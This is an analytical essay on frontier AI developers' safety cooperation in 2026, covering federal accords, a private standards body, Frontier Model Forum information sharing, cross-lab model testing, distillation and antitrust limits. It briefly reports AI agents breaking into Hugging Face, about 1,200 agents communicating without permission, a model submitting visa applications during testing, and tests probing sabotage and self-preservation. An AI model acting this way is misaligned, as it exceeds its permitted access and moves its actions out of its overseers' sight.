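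On 29 September, five days after the first report of the private plan, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, in *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. The companies agreed to voluntary internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's capacity for "tremendous self-policing", according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of Newsweek's coverage.

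The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company agreed to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls, all by 31 December. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should "aim" to have an independent committee of its board review compliance. The controls are meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump administration officials meet with signers of AI accord* (2026), so they address the kind of failure that happened at Hugging Face. But The Next Web's *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December* (2026) points out that the auditors' work has no deadline.

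The companies will probably choose their auditors before the Standards Authority exists to certify any. Each will also write its own minimum standards, so these may differ among the six companies.

| Plan | Who tests or audits | Is it binding? | What happens to an unsafe model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | A government agency, or private testers it authorises | Yes | The government can block it |
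| Hassabis, July | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Voluntary at first, compulsory later | Once the tests are compulsory, nobody can sell it in the US |
| Standards Authority, September | A private body set up by three developers | No government oversight | Not yet announced |
| White House accord, September | A team inside each company and an auditor it hires | No | The company decides |

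None of the steps due by January requires a company to give a rival anything. Each firm watches its own models and hires its own auditor. If the accord reassures officials, it does so without firms sharing any safety knowledge. The Standards Authority might lead to more sharing, because developers could more easily compare incidents reported under common standards.

### The case for the forestalling motive

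The timing of the 2026 proposals fits regulatory pressure better than it fits a fall in reputation. Hassabis published his plan two days before Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had attacked it, so he can't have been reacting to public alarm about the break-in. By then the government had already intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay new models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Axios describes these interventions as improvised regulation. Hassabis's 30-day voluntary review also closely resembles the one in Trump's June order.

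Concern about the technology could also explain the timing, since officials and developers may have been reacting to the same facts. The government intervened because it feared what the new models could do to computer security, and Amodei cited those abilities as his reason for moving from transparency rules to compulsory tests.

Some of the developers' proposals would also leave them a good deal of control. Under Hassabis's plan, developers would help design the first tests, which would become compulsory only after somebody had judged them effective. He doesn't specify who would judge them or by when. If nobody did, the tests could stay voluntary indefinitely.

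OpenAI's earlier lobbying is better evidence for the motive than anything in the 2026 proposals. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, and the governor vetoed it. In March 2025 the company proposed to the White House that developers work voluntarily with the federal government and get relief from state AI laws, which comes close to openly offering cooperation in return for fewer binding rules.

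### State laws and federal preemption

The main American laws on frontier AI have come from the states. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. Illinois followed with SB 315 in early 2026. Amodei says Anthropic helped pass all three.

Others in the industry and in Washington have tried to override state AI laws. A 2025 budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

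According to Axios, Amodei, Hassabis and Altman all want the United States to set the rules, and none of them wants a patchwork of state laws. Whether federal preemption would weaken regulation depends on what replaces the state laws. Amodei's proposal is much stricter than SB 53, which is a disclosure law, so a developer can comply with it and still release a dangerous model. Under his rules, companies would face more regulation than before, even without the state laws. The House draft bill would block state laws on AI model development for three years, but the federal duties it would create are roughly what the states already impose. A developer could support that bill largely to avoid stricter state rules.

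Neither the Standards Authority nor the accord can override a state law, because neither is a federal statute. If developers want to escape state regulation, a private standards body can help them only indirectly, by giving legislators a reason to think the problem is under control.

### The case against it

In June and again in September, Anthropic asked for a regulator that could stop it from selling its main product. In September, its policy chief, Sarah Heck, called for a national testing law with the power to block unsafe models. A company that wanted to avoid regulation would be unlikely to ask for this.

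A developer risks little money by making requests like these when nobody expects the government to grant them. Suppose a testing law would cost the developer $500 million a year. If the law has little chance of passing and the developer's support raises that chance by one percentage point, the expected cost of that support is $5 million a year, which the good publicity may justify. If the law has a real chance and the developer's support adds ten points, the expected cost is $50 million a year. Amodei was asking an administration that had publicly resisted anything like an "FDA for AI", so his essay alone is weak evidence of his motives.

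Anthropic's support for the state laws is more convincing, because those laws passed. They demanded fairly little change from Anthropic, though, since it already published its safety policy and the results of many of its tests. Its promise to admit outside evaluators immediately is also a concrete commitment, and OpenAI's matching promise shows that such a step can lead a competitor to do the same.

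The warnings are hard to reconcile with a wish to hold off regulation. In Glazer and McMillan's model, firms hold off a law by persuading legislators that it would achieve little. When Amodei said that AI agents might soon cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, he gave legislators a reason to think a law would achieve a lot. A developer mainly worried about regulation would have sounded more like Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who called such predictions "irresponsible" and unscientific.

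The developers also seem to have sought federal oversight before they settled for a private body. According to Stan, the original plan stalled because a draft executive order did not win enough support inside the administration. That account rests on unnamed sources, and federal oversight would also have had advantages for the companies, such as the power to make their competitors join. But firms trying to hold off regulation would do the reverse, offering a private body first and accepting a federal one only under pressure.

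OpenAI seems to have shifted somewhat from its 2025 position. Altman said in September that he welcomed a federal framework but that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation before acting. This could mean that he would accept a law, or that he hoped to make one seem less urgent. Anthropic's record suggests more clearly that it isn't trying to hold off regulation, so a single answer for all developers would be misleading.

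### Are the leaders trying to burden their rivals?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails, but wrote on 13 September that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate" and whose interests they protect, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The investor Chamath Palihapitiya was harsher, accusing Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic.

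The cost of testing supports the charge to some extent. A full safety review costing $20 million would take 0.04% of annual revenue at a company that earns $50 billion, but 10% at one that earns $200 million. Axios notes that the three leaders already employ the lawyers, security teams and technical staff they would need for certification.

Hassabis's plan addresses part of this. It would exempt startups and universities unless their models reached the frontier, and the board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The same rules would apply to open and closed models from any country.

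However, the exemption ends just when a challenger starts to threaten the leaders commercially. Hassabis would define a frontier model by its scores on a set of tests, so a small company that built an excellent model cheaply would face the same review as Google. Amodei's rule depends on the computing power used, so it might exempt that company. If the leaders mainly wanted to burden efficient competitors, they should prefer Hassabis's definition. That definition is also better for safety, because a low training cost doesn't make a model less dangerous.

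Open-weight developers have a more specific complaint. A strict test before release would be a bigger obstacle for them because they can't fix or recall a model that people have downloaded, but that is also a good safety reason for the test. Such a rule can protect both the public and the leading developers' profits, so evidence that it would do one doesn't rule out the other.

The cartel charge is stronger against a joint slowdown than against shared tests, because companies in a cartel profit by restricting what they sell. Hassabis suggested that the body he proposed could coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the danger became serious enough. A slowdown could raise the leaders' profits by letting them spend less on each new model, but it would also give competitors outside the agreement time to catch up, including the Chinese developers that were already close behind.

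Nvidia sells the chips that developers train models on, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales. Two weeks after Huang criticised the warnings, Nvidia signed the White House accord, which requires audits but no slowdown. Meta signed too. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke of the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended, which is an appeal to collective reputation.

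### Other reasons to want rules

A developer might want binding rules because they bind its rivals too. A company that delays a model by 30 days for testing could let a competitor release first, unless every company has to wait as long. Berkowitz doubts that companies will restrain themselves when so much money is at stake, especially if they can't be sure that competitors will do the same. A compulsory test would remove that worry and solve the free-riding problem that makes voluntary programmes hard to sustain.

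Rules can also be more predictable than officials acting without them. Anthropic expected revenue of about $3.6 billion a month in the second quarter of 2026. If the model that the government kept off the market had been due to bring in a fifth of that, the company would have lost over $700 million in a month. A month-long review that the company knew about in advance would cost less, because it could plan its contracts and computing capacity around it. A developer that has just been through an unexpected delay therefore has good reason to ask for scheduled reviews.

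A private standards body may also fill a gap the government has left. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues that AI companies already have internal safety systems and need independent standards and audits. He would rather not entrust these to a regulator that the White House controls. But Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough.

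The gap-filling and forestalling explanations predict different behaviour if Congress takes up a testing law in 2027. If developers set up the Standards Authority because there was no law, they would help write one, perhaps with the Authority as the official tester. If they were forestalling a law, they would cite the Authority as proof that Congress needn't act.

### How credible is the threat of regulation?

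Firms have reason to cooperate to hold off regulation only if they face a threat of it, and Trump's attitude made a strict federal law look unlikely in 2026. He dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes", and his June order relied on voluntary participation. If a law was never likely, the accord may be the kind of programme Lyon described, which a government adopts because it can't or won't pass something stronger. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the accord as a path towards self-regulation and largely welcomes it.

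Congress was less predictable. In September, Reason magazine reported, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. It had not become law by early December. But a developer may take even an unlikely ban seriously because a ban would cost it so much. As a hypothetical example, if a ban had a 1% chance of passing and would cost a company $500 billion, the expected loss would be $5 billion. That is ten times the expected loss from a 50% chance of a law that would cost $1 billion. Safety measures that cut the chance of the ban to 0.9% would be worth $500 million to the company.

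Officials can also act without a new law. CBS News reported in October that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law and wanted documents on safety incidents. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is also a vice chair of the AI task force, according to The Next Web, so he helps to oversee the voluntary promises of two companies that his agency is investigating. This gives the companies a strong reason to look cooperative, and a reason to be careful about what they write down after an accident.

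The accord also did not end the pressure from the White House. Trump announced the task force on 4 October (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). It first acted within about a week, after an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to Gold (2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine.

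The threat of regulation varies outside the United States. The European Union already has binding rules for the most capable general-purpose models, so an American standards body can't hold them off. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute says it does not want to mandate requirements for developers, but it hopes the practices it develops with them could later inform formal standards.

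The most immediate threat to American developers in 2026 came from officials who could delay a model, demand documents or issue a directive within days. Visible promises to the White House are a sensible response, but it is much less obvious that helping a weaker rival with safety would help, because the government's interventions that summer and autumn mostly concerned the leading developers' own models.

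## What do AI developers share, and what do the two motives leave unshared?

AI developers publish a good deal of safety research, have tested one another's models, and privately exchange warnings about attacks. They seem to share much less about their own failures or about methods that would improve a competitor's product. The private exchange is mostly among six large American companies, so it looks more like a trade between equals than an effort to help the least careful firm.

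### What developers publish

An alignment technique is a method for making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A developer that publishes one gives it to every competitor. Delaney and colleagues counted 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 39% were about training models on human feedback, which also makes the models more helpful, and 24% were about interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside a model.

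The count covers only what developers published, so most of the papers in it can have commercial value even if developers withhold most of the results that would help a competitor's product. Suppose a company runs 300 projects with commercial value and publishes one in ten, and runs 20 projects without commercial value and publishes nine in ten. It will publish 30 papers with commercial value and 18 without, while keeping 270 valuable results to itself.

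Some gaps in the published work probably exist because nobody did the research. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on the dangers of AI systems interacting with one another, and didn't expect companies' incentives to study those dangers to grow much. Two years later, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents communicated without permission during the Hugging Face incident.

Developers also publish research on competitors' models. Anthropic reports that participants in its fellowship programme and researchers at Thinking Machines generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them. The results also exposed contradictions in the written specifications that guide models' behaviour. Any developer could use these findings to improve its own specification.

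### Testing each other's models

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published results from tests they ran on each other's models. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, while Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*. Both companies used simulated situations to see whether a model would help with misuse, flatter users who were wrong, sabotage its work or try to preserve itself.

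Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. But GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more likely to help with misuse, such as making drugs. Anthropic also reported that o3 was better aligned than its own models, a finding it would have left out if it had wanted only to embarrass a competitor.

Both companies tested models that customers could already use, so they gave away little about future products. In return, each got a test designed by people who didn't share its own researchers' blind spots. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*, OpenAI said the exercise showed how developers could work together on safety, and Anthropic said it wanted to help this kind of testing mature. A company could make either statement with almost any motive.

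The tests don't seem to have become routine. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* suggests the companies were close to agreeing on further tests before the security incidents of summer 2026. If so, they were still negotiating case by case a year after the first tests.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that four developers founded in 2023, began by helping companies warn one another before they published. When Anthropic was about to describe several jailbreaks (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), the Forum helped it notify researchers at other firms. In March 2025 all the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*.

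| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Flaws that could make a model unsafe or insecure | Jailbreaks, or harmful material hidden in training data |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it | Who is attacking, and how |
| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm | Help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or acting without human direction |

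Members may use shared information only for safety and security, such as improving their tests or detecting attackers. This should make sharing less risky, because a company that reveals a weakness has some assurance that its rivals won't use the information to improve their products. But the rule is hard to enforce, because engineers can't forget the useful things they learn.

By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They had also used the shared information to write guidance on questions in biology and computer security that have both legitimate and dangerous uses. In May, the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) said the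 exchange had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

These are the Forum's own assessments, and neither document gives figures, so outsiders can't tell how often members exchange warnings or whether one company sends most of them.

### Sharing information about copied models

In April 2026 Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were also using the Forum to detect attempts to copy their models by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to a large number of questions. Anthropic had reported that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million interactions that it judged to be distillation. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told a Senate committee that month that the American companies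 treated such copying as a breach of their terms of service (Toner, 2026).

Sharing information may help because any one account might not look suspicious. Sixteen million interactions spread over 24,000 accounts is about 670 each, which a busy programmer could produce. Two companies that notice the same customer behaving oddly have better evidence than either alone.

Developers have a commercial reason for this exchange. US officials estimate that copying costs American AI companies billions of dollars in lost profits a year, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google team up to stop Chinese AI distillation threat* (2026). They also have a safety reason, because a copy may have the original's abilities without its safeguards. But lost profit is enough to explain the cooperation, so the cooperation is poor evidence that developers care about their collective reputation. *The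 American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, calls the cooperation a strong first step and presents it as a response to industrial espionage.

The exchange has limits even for this purpose. According to Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, a developer can buy records of other people's conversations with a model, which is much harder to detect than questioning the model directly. By September the American companies had taken their concerns to the authorities, and China had threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models.

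### Which knowledge is worth sharing?

A developer gains from sharing when the fall in a rival's risk of disaster, multiplied by the net harm that disaster would do to the developer, exceeds the advantage it gives up (Δp × (s − d) > c). Suppose a rival's disaster would cost the developer $20 billion in spillover harm (s) and bring it $10 billion of business from the rival's customers (d). Cutting the rival's yearly risk by one percentage point is then worth $100 million a year to the developer. These figures, like the others in the table, are invented.

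| Knowledge | Fall in the rival's yearly risk | Yearly gain from sharing | Yearly cost of sharing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning about a new attack | 0.2 points | $20 million | $2 million | Share |
| Test method | 0.1 points | $10 million | $5 million | Share |
| Alignment technique that also improves the product | 1 point | $100 million | $500 million | Keep |

In this example, the developer withholds the knowledge that would do most to prevent a disaster. It would share the technique only if the net harm from a rival's disaster exceeded $50 billion. But sharing will cost less as competitors catch up, so the developer may publish the technique a year or two later.

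A developer can benefit from sharing a warning even if it doesn't care about the industry's reputation. If its rivals respond with warnings worth $30 million a year to it, it gains from the exchange however the rivals fare. Sharing test methods carries the risk of an embarrassing score. OpenAI and Anthropic reduced that risk in 2025 by testing each other's models and publishing the results at the same time, so each had something to lose by being unfair.

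### Does the record fit either motive?

If developers mainly wanted to protect their collective reputation, we would expect them to share most after a rival's failure, and mostly with the least careful firms. The March 2025 agreement followed about a year of preparation rather than a disaster. It covers only the Forum's members, which in May 2026 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum plans to try sharing with others, starting with "other frontier AI companies", which makes sense if members want something in return.

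The reputation motive could still explain part of the exchange. The six members are among the best-known companies in the industry, so the least careful firm that the public notices may be one of them. A disaster at Google would probably frighten more of Anthropic's customers than one at a startup they had never heard of.

The timing of the agreement only mildly supports the idea that the firms wanted to hold off regulation. President Trump had revoked the federal reporting rules two months earlier, so federal regulation had become less of a threat. But states were writing their own laws, and in the month of the agreement OpenAI was asking the White House for relief from them. Announcing that competitors had begun to cooperate would have helped that request. The warnings themselves can't reassure legislators, because the firms share them privately.

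The September 2026 talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were more visible, but by then the public was alarmed and Congress was considering new laws, so either motive could explain them. Reciprocal exchange fits the Forum's record best, because its members share regularly with firms that have something to give back, and they mostly share what they lose little by disclosing.

### Why developers say less about their failures

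Disclosing a failure can bring the blame and the rules that a developer hopes to avoid. In its August 2026 report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI said that it could have reacted sooner. The next day, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that recent breaches involving AI models had led some technology and government leaders to renew their calls for curbs. OpenAI had little choice about disclosing its failure, but other developers will have seen those calls.

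Suppose a confidential report of a near miss would lower a rival's yearly risk by 0.1 percentage points, worth $10 million in the example above. If the report has a 2% chance of leaking, and a leak would cost the developer $1 billion in cancelled contracts and stricter rules, the expected cost of sharing it is $20 million. The developer is better off keeping quiet unless it can make a leak less likely or less damaging.

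The Forum acknowledges the problem in its May brief, warning that sharing loses its value quickly if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. It argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better than compulsory reporting, and that telling a competitor about a problem should not oblige a company to report it to the government. Yet none of the agreement's three categories is specifically for a company's own near misses, although a test in which a model escaped human control could count as a capability of concern.

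Legal protection like that given to American airlines' near-miss reports would make AI developers more willing to share safety information. The protection would have to exclude deliberate concealment, or a careless developer could use it to shield its worst conduct from regulators.

### When winning matters more than reputation

A developer may not want to help a rival at all if it expects enormous profits to go to whoever wins the race to build the most capable AI. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public, and had to persuade investors that they were growing fast while assuring governments that their models were safe, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Despite the competition, OpenAI still showed some caution, initially limiting the strongest hacking abilities of its Astra model to trusted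 testers. But a developer that holds back part of its own product is protecting its own reputation, and it may still refuse to teach a rival to be safer because doing so could lose it the race.

A larger prize doesn't always weaken the case for sharing. Suppose a developer has a one-in-three chance of winning, and a disaster at a rival would end the race for everybody, perhaps because governments would ban the technology. Sharing a technique that makes such a disaster 3 percentage points less likely adds 1 point to the developer's chance of winning. The developer should share it if helping the rival takes away less than 1 point. This is true whatever the size of the prize, because a larger prize increases the loss from helping the rival and the gain from avoiding the disaster by the same proportion.

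The prize does matter if a rival's disaster would only make customers warier for a year or two. Sharing the technique then reduces the risk of a limited loss of sales, but it also lowers the developer's chance of winning something much larger. If the prize is large enough, the developer will always keep the technique to itself. Developers therefore have more reason to share knowledge that prevents disasters that would stop the whole industry than knowledge that prevents ordinary scandals.

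### Developers outside the group

The firms that most need safety knowledge may not be able to receive it. In May 2026 the Forum had no Chinese members, and it didn't include xAI, which signed the White House accord four months later. The American members would find it awkward to send confidential warnings to Moonshot AI while exchanging evidence that Moonshot was copying their models.

Published research does reach these companies, but they may not use it. A small developer may lack the staff or computing power to apply a technique that Google designed for its largest models. Sharing the technique with that developer may then do little to reduce the risk of a disaster, as with an open-weight developer whose users remove the safeguards.

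### If the first disaster is too large

The older industries mostly built their sharing organisations after terrible accidents that the industry survived. AI developers may not get such a warning, because their first serious failure could be a global catastrophe, after which reputation would hardly matter.

Even a smaller disaster could do far more damage than any company would bear. Suppose a rival's model caused $5 trillion of damage, and a blameless developer was worth $1 trillion. That developer could lose at most $1 trillion, so it would ignore at least four-fifths of the harm when deciding whether to share.

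But a $1 trillion loss would still give a developer a strong reason to act beforehand. Cutting the yearly chance of that loss by one percentage point would be worth $10 billion a year, far more than the cost of sharing in the earlier examples. To act on that reason, managers have to take the danger seriously before anything like it has happened. New York's leading banks failed to do so in 1907, although they had already lived through several panics. A developer that warns of catastrophe but keeps a useful technique to itself may think the danger is remote, doubt that its rivals would use the technique, or be waiting for another developer to share first.

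### Findings that are dangerous to publish

Sometimes a developer does more good by keeping a discovery secret. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, however, so publishing them gave criminals little they could use.

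The companies handled a more serious discovery differently. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. According to Anthropic (2026), the weaknesses don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards and are not an immediate threat to the public. Both companies had told the US government, and they urged everyone to adopt the newer standards. They plan to move their own systems by mid-2027 instead of several years from now, as *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) also reports.

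They published the warning but withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries. A bank can replace its old cryptography without knowing how to break it, but an attacker needs the details. In the inequality, Δp would be negative for the method, because each additional person who knows it makes an attack more likely. A company worried about its industry's reputation should therefore also keep the method secret.

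Secrecy still makes it harder for other developers to prevent misuse. Anthropic and OpenAI are adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. A third developer whose model had the same ability would need to know roughly what to guard against. The two companies could share this through a confidential channel, and the Forum says it wants to develop and share tools that are too sensitive to release publicly.

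### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Safety knowledge often passes between organisations through individual employees, who need to know what they are allowed to say. On 1 October 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety team, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

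OpenAI first said that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October it said that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not disclose the specific violations or link them to METR.

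Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave a different account in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. Korbak, whose job was to communicate with METR, said separately that OpenAI had told him the reason was how he did so. Wang said the company's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, she had received that access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes of doing so. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he removed sensitive details before sharing material and understood that senior people at OpenAI supported the work. All three denied leaking information about OpenAI's Astra model to the press.

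OpenAI says the rules were clear, while the researchers say the company was still working out its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the policies and the evidence.

The researchers say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, OpenAI's staff may tell outside experts and competitors less, whatever the company intended. But a developer also has to enforce confidentiality if it wants rivals to trust it with their secrets. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organisations. Such guidance would help with both problems.

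### What antitrust law allows

Balesni's project sought commitments between competitors about how they build their models. Such commitments raise harder legal questions than warnings do. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or divide up customers, without considering their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

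In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) identifies four antitrust concerns about cooperation between developers: restricting output, fixing prices, dividing markets and exchanging commercially sensitive information. The table applies them to some things developers do or might do.

| Form of cooperation | Likely antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Warning one another about attacks | Low | A warning needn't mention prices, customers or plans |
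| Testing each other's released models | Low | Buyers get more information and no less choice |
| Testing unreleased models | Higher | Rivals could learn what a developer will launch, and when |
| Setting a common safety standard | Depends on the standard | It could shut out smaller competitors |
| Agreeing to slow down or pause | High | Buyers get new products later, and rivals stop competing to be first |

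Good intentions are not a complete defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The court did not accept the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers that agreed to delay their models because racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

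Sharing a safety technology can break the law if it removes the reason to improve that technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the main American carmakers, alleging that they had used an agreement to share pollution controls to delay developing and installing them. The carmakers settled without admitting this. If every AI developer had to share each safety improvement immediately, none would gain an advantage over the others by making the next one.

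Felstead argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter useful cooperation. In its 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, the government accepted that rivals sometimes need to work together, but those guidelines stopped applying in 2024. That year, Anthropic asked regulators to explain what kinds of safety coordination the law allows. Felstead suggests that Congress could adapt existing laws on information sharing and joint research, or that regulators could issue new guidance.

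OpenAI seems less worried about antitrust law. Chris Lehane, its head of global policy, said in September 2026 that its talks with Anthropic and Google needed no antitrust exemption, and he compared them to safety cooperation in aviation (凤凰网, *OpenAI、Anthropic、谷歌Deepmind展开合作，共同研究AI安全措施*, 2026, a Chinese account of a Bloomberg story). The comparison supports his point about sharing safety data, but airlines that agreed to run fewer flights would be in a very different legal position.

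In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a group of antitrust experts about the harder case, in which competing developers agree to slow or coordinate the release of new abilities. The most common answer was that developers needed no antitrust exemption but that official guidance would help, according to the Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan they have described.

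The experts disagreed about how much weight safety arguments should get. One thought the rule of reason could handle legitimate cooperation, but noted that industries have often used safety to justify standards that harm competition. Another, citing the engineers' case, objected to letting regulators trade competition against safety at all. A third believed that developers had already shown they lack the right incentives, and that the government should regulate them directly. The Chamber chose the experts and published their answers without names or numbers, so the answers are better evidence of the range of opinion than of how common each view is.

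Antitrust law can explain why developers hesitate to promise one another a slowdown. It explains their silence about near misses less well, because the Forum's members already exchange jailbreaks and threat warnings under rules their lawyers helped write. They could probably add near misses to that exchange without much more antitrust risk if the reports left out prices, customers and launch plans.
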